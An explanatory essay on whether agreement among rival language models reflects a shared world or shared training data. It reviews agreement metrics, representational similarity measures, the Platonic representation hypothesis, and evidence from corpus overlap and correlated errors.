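# Do language models agree because of the world or because of shared training data? The experiments that can tell

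## What it means for models to agree, and why the cause is hard to see

A large language model is a computer program that predicts text, and the chatbots of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other developers run on such models. Models from rival developers often give the same answer to the same question, including the same wrong answer. There are two main explanations. The world explanation is that the models have learned the same facts and regularities of the world. The shared-data explanation is that they learned from the same text, or from text that people produced in similar ways. Which explanation is correct matters to anyone who takes agreement among models as a sign that an answer is right.

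*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models from twelve providers on 305 multiple-choice questions, each with four options and one correct answer. The models had no internet access. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 90.5% right, and the weakest, Command R, got 57.7%. When models failed, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 got 84.3% right, which was worse than the best model alone, although at least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions.

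Suppose a lawyer in Bogotá asks five language models a question and all five pick option C. If the models reached C independently, she has good reason to be more confident. But if they all learned from text containing the same mistaken sentence, the four answers after the first add very little. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) illustrates the problem with ten models judging other models' work. Eight of the ten prefer response A, but three of those eight share a blind spot. In the extreme case, those three votes should count as one, which reduces the total from eight to six.

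### Same answers and same errors

In the simplest sense, agreement is the share of questions on which two models give the same answer, whether or not it is right. This number is easy to compute and easy to misread. Take two models that are each 90% accurate on four-option questions, and suppose that their errors have nothing to do with each other. Both are right on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the questions. Both are wrong on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, and if each picks at random among the three wrong options, they coincide on a third of that. So the two models agree

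$$0.9 \times 0.9 + \frac{0.1 \times 0.1}{3} = 81.3\%$$

of the time. Two models that are each 60% accurate would agree only 41.3% of the time under the same assumptions. Raw agreement mostly reflects accuracy.

The Colombian data show how raw agreement can mislead. Manrique and colleagues grouped their models by raw agreement and found that the strong models form a tight cluster, with Claude Opus 4.5 closer to Gemini than to the related Claude Sonnet 4.5. They take this as a sign that shared answers reflect shared competence more than shared training lineage. But strong models would cluster in this analysis whatever the cause of their mistakes. Applied to the models' accuracy figures, the formula above gives 79% agreement for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 and 40% for the two weakest models, even with no connection between the errors.

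Error agreement removes most of this problem. It measures how often two models give the same wrong answer on the questions both get wrong. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used this measure on two large leaderboards. The baseline for models that err at random is 1/3 on four-option questions, which have three wrong options, and would be 1/9 on ten-option questions.

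Error agreement is also less affected when some questions are hard for everybody. Suppose both models always get half the questions right and are each 80% accurate on the other half, again with unrelated errors. Each still averages 90%. The share of questions that both get wrong doubles from 1% to 2%, but their error agreement is still a third.

Counting shared errors gives a small sample when both models are strong. If the errors of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 were unrelated, we would expect both models to fail on about four of the 305 Colombian questions.

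The 1/3 baseline is too simple because models tend to favor some option positions regardless of content. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) shuffled the options of 48 graduate-level science questions and found that GPT-4.1 and its smaller version chose D only about 15% or 16% of the time, wherever the right answer was. If two models, when wrong, choose B, C and D with probabilities of 42%, 42% and 16%, they give the same answer 38% of the time from this habit alone. Ding therefore compared the observed rate with a baseline that accounts for how often each model picks each letter when wrong. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both failed on 14 questions and gave the same wrong answer on ten of them, or 71%, against a baseline of 38%. With Claude Opus 4.7, the rate was 50% against 27%, on twelve questions, and chance could still explain the difference.

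Even this correction doesn't account for models choosing some wrong options more often than others. If one wrong option attracts 80% of all errors and the other two attract 10% each, two models will pick the same wrong option on 66% of the questions they both get wrong (0.64 + 0.01 + 0.01), even if nothing else links them. The two explanations differ on why every model is drawn to that option, and the rate of error agreement can't settle the question.

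Faulty questions and answer keys can also make models appear to share errors. All 15 models missed five of the Colombian questions, but one of these was ambiguous, another depended on contested doctrine, and a third asked about a resolution whose text the models had not received. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) describes a chemistry problem to which four models answered 1900 kJ per mole. The key gave the same quantity as 11.44 kJ per gram. Comparing only the numbers would misclassify the models' agreement as a shared error.

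100% is not always the right upper limit for agreement, because a model that draws its answers at random from the probabilities it has learned may disagree with itself. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) measured agreement above chance and found +0.272 between GPT-5.4 and a second run of itself, +0.203 between GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5, and +0.040 between two human readers. By this measure, the models from two rival companies agreed about three-quarters as much as GPT-5.4 agreed with itself.

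### Similar representations

Two models can also be similar internally. As a model processes a sentence, it turns the sentence into long lists of numbers called representations. Researchers can't compare these lists directly, because each model has its own coordinate system and often a different number of coordinates. Instead, they compare how each model arranges the same inputs. Representational similarity is high when inputs that lie close together in one model also lie close together in the other.

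One common measure is centered kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith and colleagues introduced in 2019. For each model, one computes how similar every input is to every other input, after subtracting the average so that only differences count. This gives two tables, one per model, and CKA measures how closely they match:

$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}^{2}}\;\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}L_{ij}^{2}}}$$

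The entry in row i and column j of table K is the similarity of inputs i and j in the first model, and table L holds the same for the second. The sum in the numerator is large when the same pairs of inputs are similar in both models. Up to a constant factor, it is the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), a measure of statistical dependence. The denominator scales the result to between 0 and 1. Linear CKA stays the same when either model's representations are rotated or uniformly rescaled.

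Suppose two toy models represent each of three inputs (dog, cat, lorry) by a single number. Model A assigns them 1, 1 and −2, and model B assigns them 10, 10 and 40. The numbers differ, but both models put dog and cat at the same point and lorry far away, so CKA is exactly 1. If we pair the inputs wrongly, matching A's dog with B's lorry and A's lorry with B's dog, CKA falls to 0.25 rather than zero, even though the pairing is meaningless.

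A shuffled control is necessary because, without one, a reader can't tell how much of a CKA of, say, 0.4 comes from the general shape of the two sets of numbers. In *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026) compared models of different languages on translated sentences. They kept one language's sentences in order and randomly reordered the other's, so that no sentence was paired with its translation. On one set of sentences, the average CKA was 0.78 for true translations and 0.17 after shuffling. The models and sentences are the same both times, so the gap measures how similarly the models arrange matching meanings.

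Mutual nearest neighbours is a more local measure. For each input i, one lists the k inputs closest to it in each model and takes the fraction that the two lists share:

$$\frac{1}{k}\left|\mathcal{N}^{a}_{k}(i)\cap\mathcal{N}^{b}_{k}(i)\right|$$

If the two nearest neighbours of "dog" are "wolf" and "cat" in one model and "wolf" and "fox" in the other, the score for "dog" is one half. The two models' overall score is the average over all inputs. The score expected by chance depends heavily on the number of inputs. With ten neighbours per input and a thousand inputs, two unrelated models would share about 1% of their neighbours, but with two neighbours and only five inputs they would share half. Huh and colleagues used this measure in 2024 to support the Platonic representation hypothesis, the claim that models converge on a shared representation of reality as they grow more capable.

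Neither measure is always reliable. Zhou and colleagues, citing earlier work, note that a few high-variance components can dominate CKA, that a network's width and depth can inflate it, and that nearest-neighbour scores can change with the number of inputs. Shang, Tang and colleagues (2026) computed several similarity scores in *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities*. One of them lay between 0.87 and 0.96 in every condition, including for untrained networks with random weights, so a high value on that score is not evidence that either the world or text made the models similar.

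### How developers train a model

To train a language model, developers cut a corpus, a very large body of text, into tokens (words and pieces of words). The model assigns a probability to each possible next token from the tokens so far. The training procedure then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Repeating this over the whole corpus lowers the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token.

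This procedure never checks the text against the world. If writers follow a certain phrase with X 70% of the time and with Y the other 30%, the model does best at its task by assigning X and Y those same probabilities, whichever is true. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) observes that the model initially learns the distribution of language from a corpus that inevitably contains errors and half-truths.

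Models can also answer unanimously when their training text only mildly favours one answer. Suppose two models learn from entirely different documents, but both sets favour one answer over another by 70% to 30%. If each model picks its answer at random in those proportions, they agree 58% of the time (0.49 + 0.09), but if each gives its most probable answer, they agree every time. Manrique and colleagues ran their models at a temperature of 0, the setting that favours the most probable answer.

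Before training starts, a random number called the seed fixes the initial weights and usually the order of the data. Two runs on the same corpus with different seeds produce different models. The training data contains nothing written after a date called the training cutoff. After the main training, developers usually tune the model on examples of instructions and good responses, and often on ratings of its answers, so that it behaves like an assistant.

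Willison's blog (2026) describes talkie, a language model whose training corpus and cutoff are unusually easy to state. Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford trained it on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, then made a chat version by tuning it on instruction-response pairs from reference works of the same period.

### Why the cause is hard to see

Most large models draw much of their training text from the public web, so their training data overlaps. That text also describes the world. If ten models all answer that Paris is the capital of France, they might agree because Paris is the capital or because countless web pages contain that sentence. Both explanations predict the agreement equally well, so in ordinary use we can learn almost nothing from agreement on true answers about which explanation is right.

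Two training corpora may contain the same texts (shared documents) or different texts that carry the same human beliefs, emphases and mistakes (shared descriptions). Removing every shared document would leave the shared descriptions, so it would not be enough to separate the effect of the world from that of shared training data. For example, the four models that answered in kJ per mole followed a chemists' convention, which a model could learn from almost any chemistry textbook.

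Even when models share an error, the cause can be hard to see, because a model can go wrong by generalising from true facts as well as by repeating a false claim in its training data. In 2025 users noticed that GPT-5 and Claude insisted that a seahorse emoji exists. According to heise online's *ChatGPT turns off when asked for seahorse emoji*, there has never been one, though many people remember it. The researcher Theia Vogel, quoted in duncan.dev's *Why do LLMs freak out over the seahorse emoji?*, offers two explanations. The models may have picked up the false memory from the people who wrote their training data, or they may have generalised, as people do, from the many other sea creatures that have an emoji. Both explanations fit the behaviour. In a later poll by the company Opper, three of four models correctly denied that the emoji exists, and only Grok 4.20 affirmed it.

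The car wash question raises the same difficulty. Someone wants to wash their car at a car wash 100 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, reports that Claude, GPT-4 and Gemini all recommended walking, which leaves the car at home. In *The Model Says Walk* (2026), six of seven open models made the same mistake, and hiding the distance moved all seven towards driving, so the short distance triggers the advice to walk. People do walk short distances, but doing so is also standard advice in human writing, and the shared mistake doesn't show whether the models learned the fact or the advice.

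A third possible cause is shared method, meaning a common architecture, a common training objective or similar later tuning. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models to name a tree, and 95% of the answers were "oak". Any tree would have been correct, so the world did not require this answer. Word frequency did not predict the models' favourite answers well either. Of the words the models gave in each category, the favourite was the most common in general use in only 14 of 96 categories. Parikh also compared successive training stages in three series of open models, and found that tuning on example responses moved answers the most towards those of other models. That points to method, though the tuning examples are also text, and developers may well draw them from similar sources.

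Comparing finished models from different companies varies several of these causes at once. *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (2026) compared models by their attention, the mechanism that determines how much each token in a text affects the processing of others. Agreement averaged 0.821 between models trained from different seeds and 0.755 between models from different labs with different data, while a control with mismatched documents gave 0.014. Changing the lab and data therefore lowered agreement only modestly. But the labs' training sets may still have shared documents, and even sets with no document in common can describe the same world in the same way.

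## The case that models agree because they learn the same world

On this view, language models agree because their training text describes the same world, whoever wrote it. Two corpora with no documents in common still describe the same rivers, prices and diseases, so a model that predicts either corpus well may have to learn the regularities behind both.

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) was the first paper to state this view in full. It argues that neural networks with different training data, objectives and even kinds of input are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, whose prisoners see only shadows on a wall. In this analogy, a photograph of a dog on a beach and a sentence describing it are shadows of the same scene, and a good enough model of either should recover something of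 the scene.

The hypothesis is about representations and applies less directly to answers. Huh and colleagues draw one consequence for answers, which is that larger models should state fewer falsehoods if models are converging on an accurate model of reality and their training data is a sufficiently lossless and diverse set of measurements.

### Evidence from images and text

The most important evidence comes from comparing models trained on different kinds of data. Huh and colleagues took 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia, ran the images through vision models and the captions through language models, and counted how many of each item's ten nearest neighbours were the same in both models. Language models that were better at predicting text shared more neighbours with the vision models, though the trend was very weak under CKA, another measure of alignment. Shared documents can't easily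 explain the overlap, because some of these vision models learned from images alone.

The highest score was 0.16 out of a possible 1. Two unrelated models would score about 0.01 with these settings, or somewhat more, because Huh and colleagues kept the best-matching pair of layers. So the overlap is well above chance, but most neighbours differ. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining mismatch is noise or a real difference between the models.

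"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" also compares how colours are arranged in images and in language models. The image arrangement comes from how often colours occur together in 300,000 pairs of nearby pixels in small photographs, and the language arrangement comes from models' representations of 20 colour words. Both roughly match the arrangement found in human perception. The pixel statistics used no text, so shared documents can't have produced the match. But the colour words come from people, who named what human eyes see.

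### Three reasons to expect convergence

Huh and colleagues first argue that the more tasks a model must do, the fewer solutions work. Suppose a model can only sort four animals (a bat, a sparrow, a mouse and a trout) into groups, and treats all the animals in a group as the same. There are 15 ways to do this. If the model has to tell flying animals from the rest, only 4 of the 15 work, because no group may mix the two kinds. If it also has to tell mammals from the rest, only one works, with each animal in a group of its own. Any two models that can do both tasks must use the same grouping.

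In this example the tasks determine the result, and a language model's tasks come from text. Huh and colleagues argue that as datasets grow, a model that does well on its dataset also gets better at capturing reality. That is true if the dataset is a fair sample of reality, but adding more web text only makes it a better sample of web text, including the false claims that writers repeat. Huh and colleagues accept a similar point about bias, since they expect larger models to reflect the biases in their data more accurately without removing them.

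Their second argument is that larger models are more likely to reach the same solution. A small model may be unable to represent the best solution, so different small models end up with different approximations. A larger model can represent more functions, so the best solution is more likely to be among them. This assumes that a best solution exists and is roughly the same for models trained in different ways. Two models trained on different corpora have the same best solution only if the corpora have similar statistics, which could come from the world or from how people write. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) also gives a reason to doubt that models and their capacity can fully explain alignment, since any measured representation depends partly on the inputs that researchers choose.

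Two models could give the same answers but compute them in different ways. Huh and colleagues reply that neural networks favour simple fits to their data, and that larger networks do so more strongly. For example, many rules fit the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 and give different next numbers, but a preference for simplicity leads to 10. This supports the world explanation if the world follows simple rules, and Huh and colleagues mention the suggestion that the laws of nature do. But language models are fitted to what people write, and a popular oversimplification can be simpler than the truth. The preference for simplicity also comes partly from how developers build and train networks, so any convergence that depends on it would be partly due to shared methods.

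These arguments give reasons to expect a common solution, but they don't establish that it is a model of the world. Huh and colleagues offer a mathematical argument that it is.

### The formal argument

Huh and colleagues imagine a world made up of a sequence of separate events. Each event produces an observation, such as a photograph or a sentence. Observations match events one to one, so each event has exactly one photograph, which no other event shares.

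A learner then receives real pairs of observations, which occurred close together in time, and random pairs, whose members were drawn independently. It learns to tell the two kinds of pair apart, which is known as contrastive learning.

Take a world with three events: rain (30% of the time), open umbrellas (30%) and sunbathing (40%). Suppose that 12% of real pairs consist of rain followed by umbrellas. Among random pairs the share is 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%. If the learner receives as many real pairs as random ones, the odds that a rain–umbrella pair is real are 12 to 9. The best possible learner outputs the logarithm of these odds, which is ln(12/9) = 0.29. This quantity is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of the two events:

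$$\mathrm{PMI}(a,b)=\log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}$$

Here P(a,b) is the probability that a real pair consists of a and b, and P(a) and P(b) are the overall probabilities of each. PMI is positive when two events occur together more often than they would by chance, and negative when they do so less often. In the table, umbrellas have the same figures as rain.

| Pair | Share of real pairs | Share of random pairs | PMI |
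|---|---|---|---|
| rain, rain | 16% | 9% | 0.58 |
| rain, umbrellas | 12% | 9% | 0.29 |
| rain, sunbathing | 2% | 12% | −1.79 |
| sunbathing, sunbathing | 36% | 16% | 0.81 |

The learner has to produce these numbers from its representations. It assigns each observation a vector f, a list of numbers, and scores a pair by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the products. At the best solution,

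$$\langle f(a),f(b)\rangle=\mathrm{PMI}(a,b)+c$$

where c is the same constant for every pair. Suitable vectors don't exist for every possible table. Huh and colleagues prove that they exist if the world is smooth enough, which roughly means that each event tends to recur close to itself. In the example, they exist with c = 0.6.

A second learner sees sentences instead of photographs. Each event has exactly one sentence, so two sentences occur together exactly as often as the two events do. The sentence learner therefore has the same table as the photograph learner and learns the same similarities, although neither has seen the other's data.

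### When observations lose information

The last step assumes that observations match events one to one. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026), which rejects the Platonic reading, points out that this assumption makes the PMI table identical in every kind of observation. Real text doesn't satisfy the assumption. If a writer uses "wet weather" for both rain and umbrellas, a model trained on text can't tell the two events apart, however much text it gets. Huh and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest that the information shared by two kinds of data limits how closely models trained on them can align. In their tests, longer and more detailed captions brought language models closer to vision models.

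Writers also choose what to mention. Suppose they report every case in which sunbathing coincides with rain or umbrellas, because such cases are odd, but only a quarter of all other pairs. In the resulting text, the PMI of rain and sunbathing is −0.64 instead of −1.79. Two language models trained on separate collections of this text would agree on −0.64, and both would overestimate how often people sunbathe in the rain. The derivation would still explain why the models agree, but the value they agree on would reflect what writers choose to mention.

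Language models also don't learn by telling real pairs from random ones. In *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, Balestriero and LeCun (2026) call the argument of Huh and colleagues idealized and point out that it leaves the training methods in use without a proof. They offer a proof for joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), networks that learn to give similar representations to two related views. The best image network and the best text network learn the same representation, up to a rotation, if every view fully determines its scene, the training pairs for images and texts relate the same scenes, and the training problem has only one best solution apart from rotations.

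Next-token prediction is a poor case in their framework because its two views are the beginning of a document and its continuation, which can share an author's wording as well as a subject. Balestriero and LeCun instead trained a text network on pairs of texts about the same image. It scored 0.184 on the image–text benchmark of Huh and colleagues, compared with 0.154 for Qwen2.5-72B, a language model 660 times its size. Training a text model to capture what two descriptions share, which is mainly the scene, therefore brings it closer to a model of images. This fits the world explanation, and it also suggests that ordinary language models learn a good deal from text besides the scenes it describes.

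In *Same-State Pairs Make One JEPA Proof of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis Vacuous*, Li (2026) objects to the proof. If each view fully determines its scene, and every training pair shows a single scene twice, training gives no information about how different scenes relate to each other. With 60 scenes and 8 dimensions, two networks can both reach a perfect score even though no rotation makes their representations match at all. The proof avoids this problem if its pairs also link different but related scenes, but it must then assume that the best solution is unique, which the experiments don't establish. Li adds that captions show only part of an image, so the theorem doesn't cover the experiments, but they are still evidence that some kinds of training pair align representations better than others.

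### Translating between models without a dictionary

A text-embedding model turns a passage into a single vector, so that passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether they could translate one model's vectors into another's without any passage that both models had processed. They propose a stronger version of the Platonic hypothesis, in which networks trained with the same objective on the same kind of data share a structure that makes this translation possible, even if their datasets and architectures differ.

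The method, vec2vec, trains small networks to map each model's vectors into a common space and out again. It has no correct translations to learn from, so it relies on indirect requirements. Translated vectors must be indistinguishable from genuine ones to another network trained to tell them apart. A vector translated into the other model's space and back must return to where it started. The similarities between different passages' vectors must also be preserved in translation.

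For each pair of models, Jha and colleagues trained the translator on two sets of a million passages with no passage in common. They then checked how often a translated vector was closest to the correct one among 8,192 candidates. The translator succeeded 91% of the time from GTE, a model built on the older language model BERT, to GTR, which is built on a different one called T5. Leaving the vectors unchanged gave 0%. Pairs of models with a common ancestor are less informative, because they can match without translation, as GTE and another BERT-based model, Stella, did every time.

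Translation was less accurate on less familiar material. On medical records, translation from GTR to the model E5 found the correct match only 1% of the time. Translation from GTE to CLIP, which learned partly from images, found almost no correct matches, although some other models did better with CLIP.

Jha and colleagues call their findings compelling evidence for the stronger hypothesis. The successful translations show that different models arrange passages in very similar shapes, since the method had no dictionary. But they are weak evidence about the cause. The method was trained only on passages from one collection of search queries and Wikipedia answers, and the embedding models had also learned from human text. The results were weaker for CLIP and medical records, which could be because the shared structure came from ordinary text or because pictures and medical jargon carry different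 information about the world.

### Directions that models share

Shang and colleagues tested whether models agree on directions rather than positions. Two maps of a city may use different coordinates and still show the same direction from the station to the museum. Similarly, the direction from "cat" to "dog" may be the same in two models even if the words' positions differ between them.

The study compared 44 models, 25 for images and 19 for text. It reduced each model's representations to 500 dimensions and rescaled them so that no direction dominated. For each pair of models, it then fitted a single rotation or reflection on 10,000 matched items and measured agreement on other items. A score of 1 means the two representations point in the same direction, and 0 means they are unrelated. The individual inputs were photographs and their captions, and the concepts were categories such as "dog",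 each represented by the average of its examples.

| Models compared | Positions of inputs | Directions between inputs | Directions between concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two vision models | 0.31 | 0.45 | 0.73 |
| Two language models | 0.36 | 0.73 | 0.91 |
| One of each | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.49 |

The concept scores may be somewhat too high because Shang and colleagues split concepts at random. Closely related concepts could fall on both sides of the split, with one breed of dog used to fit the rotation and another to test it.

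They give three reasons why overlapping training data is not the whole explanation. One is that vision and language models agree although they learn from different kinds of data. Training on images paired with text can't account for this, because DINO, which learned without captions, matched the language model Llama almost as well as CLIP, which learned with them (0.306 against 0.311). This is the best of the three reasons, but shared descriptions could still contribute to the agreement, because people choose what to photograph as well as what to write about, and both choices may favour the same subjects.

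Agreement also persists between models with very different training sets. A vision model trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, had an agreement score of 0.38 with a much larger CLIP model trained on images and text from the web. Shared documents are therefore a less likely explanation, though both models learned from photographs that people took and put online.

The remaining reason is that directions in untrained networks barely agree. This rules out architecture alone as the cause, but it doesn't help us choose between the world and shared data, because an untrained network hasn't learned from either.

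Language models agree with each other much more than with vision models (0.73 versus 0.31). The extra agreement could come from shared text or from facts that text conveys better than pictures do, such as prices and laws. Shang and colleagues concede that today's large models can't have completely independent training data, and that separating the effects of shared data from those of a shared world remains an open question. Comparing models that were each trained on a single language reduces the overlap in documents, but the models may still learn from similar descriptions.

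*Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) studied networks that learn to predict how an environment behaves. It found evidence that networks trained on the same environment converge, within limits that depended on their architecture.

### A more modest claim

Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, distinguish a strong reading of the Platonic hypothesis, that models recover the structure of reality, from a modest one, that they converge on a shared statistical model of whatever structure generates their observations. Huh and colleagues leave room for the modest reading, since they allow an "event" to be any variable that indexes observations, even one with no further physical meaning. But they also compare their hypothesis to the view that successful science converges on the truth, which Landau and Keren take as a sign of the strong reading.

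The modest claim is easier to defend because it doesn't require text to be an accurate record of anything. But it gives the lawyer in Bogotá no reason to believe an answer is correct when five models agree on it. The structure that generates legal text includes both the law and the habits and mistakes of the people who write about it. A model that captured this structure perfectly would repeat a common mistake as often as lawyers make it. So the modest claim is compatible with the shared-data explanation.

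Landau and Keren argue that similarity between models doesn't justify moving from the modest claim to the strong one. They draw on a problem the philosopher Jerry Fodor raised about minds. If the same brain state occurs when someone sees a dog and when they see a horse in poor light, we can't tell from the state alone whether it represents dogs or something broader. Similarly, an internal state in a language model may correlate both with a fact and with people writing that fact down. Finding the same state in a second model doesn't show which of the two it represents.

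They suggest studying what an internal state does, including how it contributes to success and failure at a task. The most useful tasks for testing the world explanation would be those on which a model that follows the facts and a model that follows the text give different answers.

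## The case that models agree because they learn from the same text

A model trained only on text can learn about the world only through what people wrote. It has no direct way to learn what writers leave out, and when most writers repeat a mistake, every model does better in training by repeating it too. According to the shared-data explanation, this is why models from rival developers give the same answers.

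The shared-text explanation is most convincing when models give the same wrong answer, because that answer doesn't match any fact but may be a common misconception that appears in thousands of documents. The same reasoning applies to questions about invented things, where there is no fact for models to agree on.

### What training corpora have in common

The argument depends on developers using similar text, and openly documented corpora are similar. Many start from Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive that has published snapshots of the web since 2007. *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (2024), a Mozilla Foundation study by Stefan Baack, found that at least 64% of 47 language models published between 2019 and 2023 were trained on filtered versions of the archive.

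*A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) sorts the usual sources into web pages, books, Wikipedia, code and others. One of the open mixtures in *SlimPajama-DC* (2023) took 52.2% of its tokens from Common Crawl and 26.7% from C4, a cleaned version of Common Crawl data. Common Crawl therefore supplied 79% of the text. Code made up 5.2%, books 4.2% and Wikipedia 3.8%.

Developers also share tools for deciding which web pages to keep. *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training* (2024) describes seven popular open datasets whose makers all extracted text from Common Crawl, filtered it with simple rules, removed duplicates and used a trained classifier to select good pages. Teams often borrow each other's rules. Dolma uses rules from C4 and another corpus, MassiveText, according to *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024), and *DataComp-LM* (2024)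 adopts those of RefinedWeb.

When teams reuse a filtering rule, it can remove the same kind of text from several corpora. For example, C4's rules drop lines without English end punctuation, which informal Arabic text often lacks. Wikipedia also influences more of the training data than its own small share, because RedPajama's makers trained a classifier to prefer web pages that resemble Wikipedia. But teams apply the four steps differently, and their choices greatly affect what text remains.

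Exact comparisons can underestimate how much text training corpora share, because they miss matches when two teams clean the same page differently. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) found that half of RedPajama's unique documents came from C4. It also found that C4's documents made up only 0.04% of mC4-en, even though mC4-en came from a superset of the crawl data used for C4. Formatting differences probably explain the low figure for mC4-en.

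Alrashed and Orabona (2025), in *Mix, MinHash, and Match*, pooled seven Arabic corpora and grouped near-duplicates, which they defined as documents sharing at least an estimated 80% of their five-character sequences. Keeping one document per group reduced the pool from 300.9 to 177.8 billion tokens, a drop of 41%. The drop was 45% for Turkish and 42% for Hindi. Some of these near-duplicates may have been within a single corpus.

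Some corpora overlap little with others. About nine in ten documents in the German academic corpus *RefinedGAW* (2026) had no likely match in the German datasets its makers checked. In ArabicWeb24, one of the seven Arabic corpora, 94% of documents remained after deduplication, but the procedure keeps the first copy it finds, so the processing order may have raised that figure.

All these figures count shared documents, but shared descriptions are much harder to count. A German lecture script and an English encyclopedia article may contain the same textbook simplification without having a sentence in common.

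A model can also learn from text generated by another developer's model. In 2023, researchers at Stanford made the chatbot Alpaca by tuning a Meta model on 52,000 examples generated by an OpenAI model. Chatbot answers that people post online can end up in later web crawls. Both routes could spread a mistake that no human writer made.

It is unclear how much of this applies to the leading commercial models, because their developers disclose so little. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* gave companies an average of 40 points out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier, and found them most opaque about training data and computing power. That edition added new criteria and companies, so the drop may overstate the decline in transparency. But Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports poor scores on data in all three years. Meta published no technical report for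 Llama 4, as Stanford HAI notes in *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*.

Researchers could trace gender and racial biases in older word-embedding models back to the training text. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets* (2025) points out that larger datasets and secrecy about their contents now make this harder. Based on the open corpora, it is reasonable to guess that the training data for Claude, GPT and Gemini overlap heavily, but outsiders can't measure how much.

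### The component-sharing hypothesis

Even heavy overlap in training data doesn't prove that models will make the same mistakes. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) proposed a testable claim, the component-sharing hypothesis, that systems built from common parts, such as training data or a base model, will tend to fail the same people. Their motivating example was a job applicant whom every employer rejects because they all use similar software.

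Their measure divides how often all systems fail together by how often they would do so if their failures were unrelated:

$$H=\frac{P(\text{all systems fail})}{P(\text{system 1 fails})\times\cdots\times P(\text{system }k\text{ fails})}$$

If two systems each fail 10% of people, and their failures are independent, we would expect both to fail 1% of people. If both actually fail 3%, then H, the ratio of the actual rate to the expected rate, is 3.

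To test the effect of shared data, Bommasani and colleagues trained small models on tables of personal records. In one test using German credit records, one model predicted whether a loan was good or bad, and another predicted whether its amount was above 2,000. The two models learned either from the same records or from separate samples of the same dataset. Sharing records generally increased H but barely changed error rates. There were exceptions, and the difference in H disappeared as the samples grew.

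Two large samples from one source have nearly the same statistics, so it makes little difference whether they contain the same records. If this carries over from small tables to web-scale text, language models trained on text from the same source could fail in the same ways even if their training data shared no documents.

The results for shared base models were mixed. Bommasani and colleagues trained image models to detect earrings and necklaces in photographs of celebrities. Models built on CLIP failed together less often than models trained only on the celebrity photographs, the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that CLIP's much broader training data kept the models from learning the quirks of one small dataset. In text classification, shared failures were most common when the base model's parameters were left unchanged, as predicted. But changing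 less than 0.1% of the parameters reduced shared failures about as much as changing all of them.

*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) provides newer evidence from AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks in several steps. Two agents running on the same model failed 39.4% and 37.2% of their missions. If their failures had been unrelated, both would have failed on 14.6% of missions, but both failed on 36.3%, which makes H about 2.5. Agents running on different vendors' models also failed together. Even in the condition with the weakest link, the odds of one agent failing were about 18 times higher when the other had failed. Hard missions cause some of this, because they raise the failure rate of any agent, whatever its training data.

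### Four models and 300 writing systems

In *The Digital Afterlife of Empires*, Fukui (2026) argues that shared text explains the errors of four models from different developers. He asked Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o, Grok-3-mini and DeepSeek-V3 ten yes-or-no questions about each of 300 writing systems, such as whether a script runs from right to left or has a pictographic origin. The models got between 74.5% and 81.5% right, and all four were wrong on 172 of the 3,000 questions.

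If the models' errors had been unrelated, we would expect only five or six such items. Two models that both get a yes-or-no question wrong must give the same answer, so error agreement is uninformative here. The evidence is how often they fail together and in which direction.

In 137 of the 172 cases, the models attributed a feature to a script that lacks it, according to the answer key. In the other 35, they missed a feature that the script has. The question of whether a script was used for religion accounted for 75 cases, and in all of them the models answered "yes" where the key has "no". Without that question, the split was 62 to 35. Fukui compares this with an even split, which doesn't account for how many items have "no" as their correct answer. If most do, unbiased errors would also lean towards "yes".

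Fukui also measured how far each model's errors on each feature departed from what its base rate would predict. These departures were very similar across models, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.98, where 1 would mean that two models ranked the features identically. So the models misjudged the same features even though they differed in which scripts they knew well, where the correlations were only 0.37 to 0.58.

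He then argues by elimination. If the errors came from one developer's choices, they should differ between models, but the four developers made different choices about architecture, data mixture and tuning, and the models still made the same errors. He says the models share text from the same web, and concludes that this text must be the cause. He suggests that most writing about lesser-known scripts comes from outsiders, such as missionaries and Orientalist scholars, and that models have learned to associate unfamiliar scripts with sacred use.

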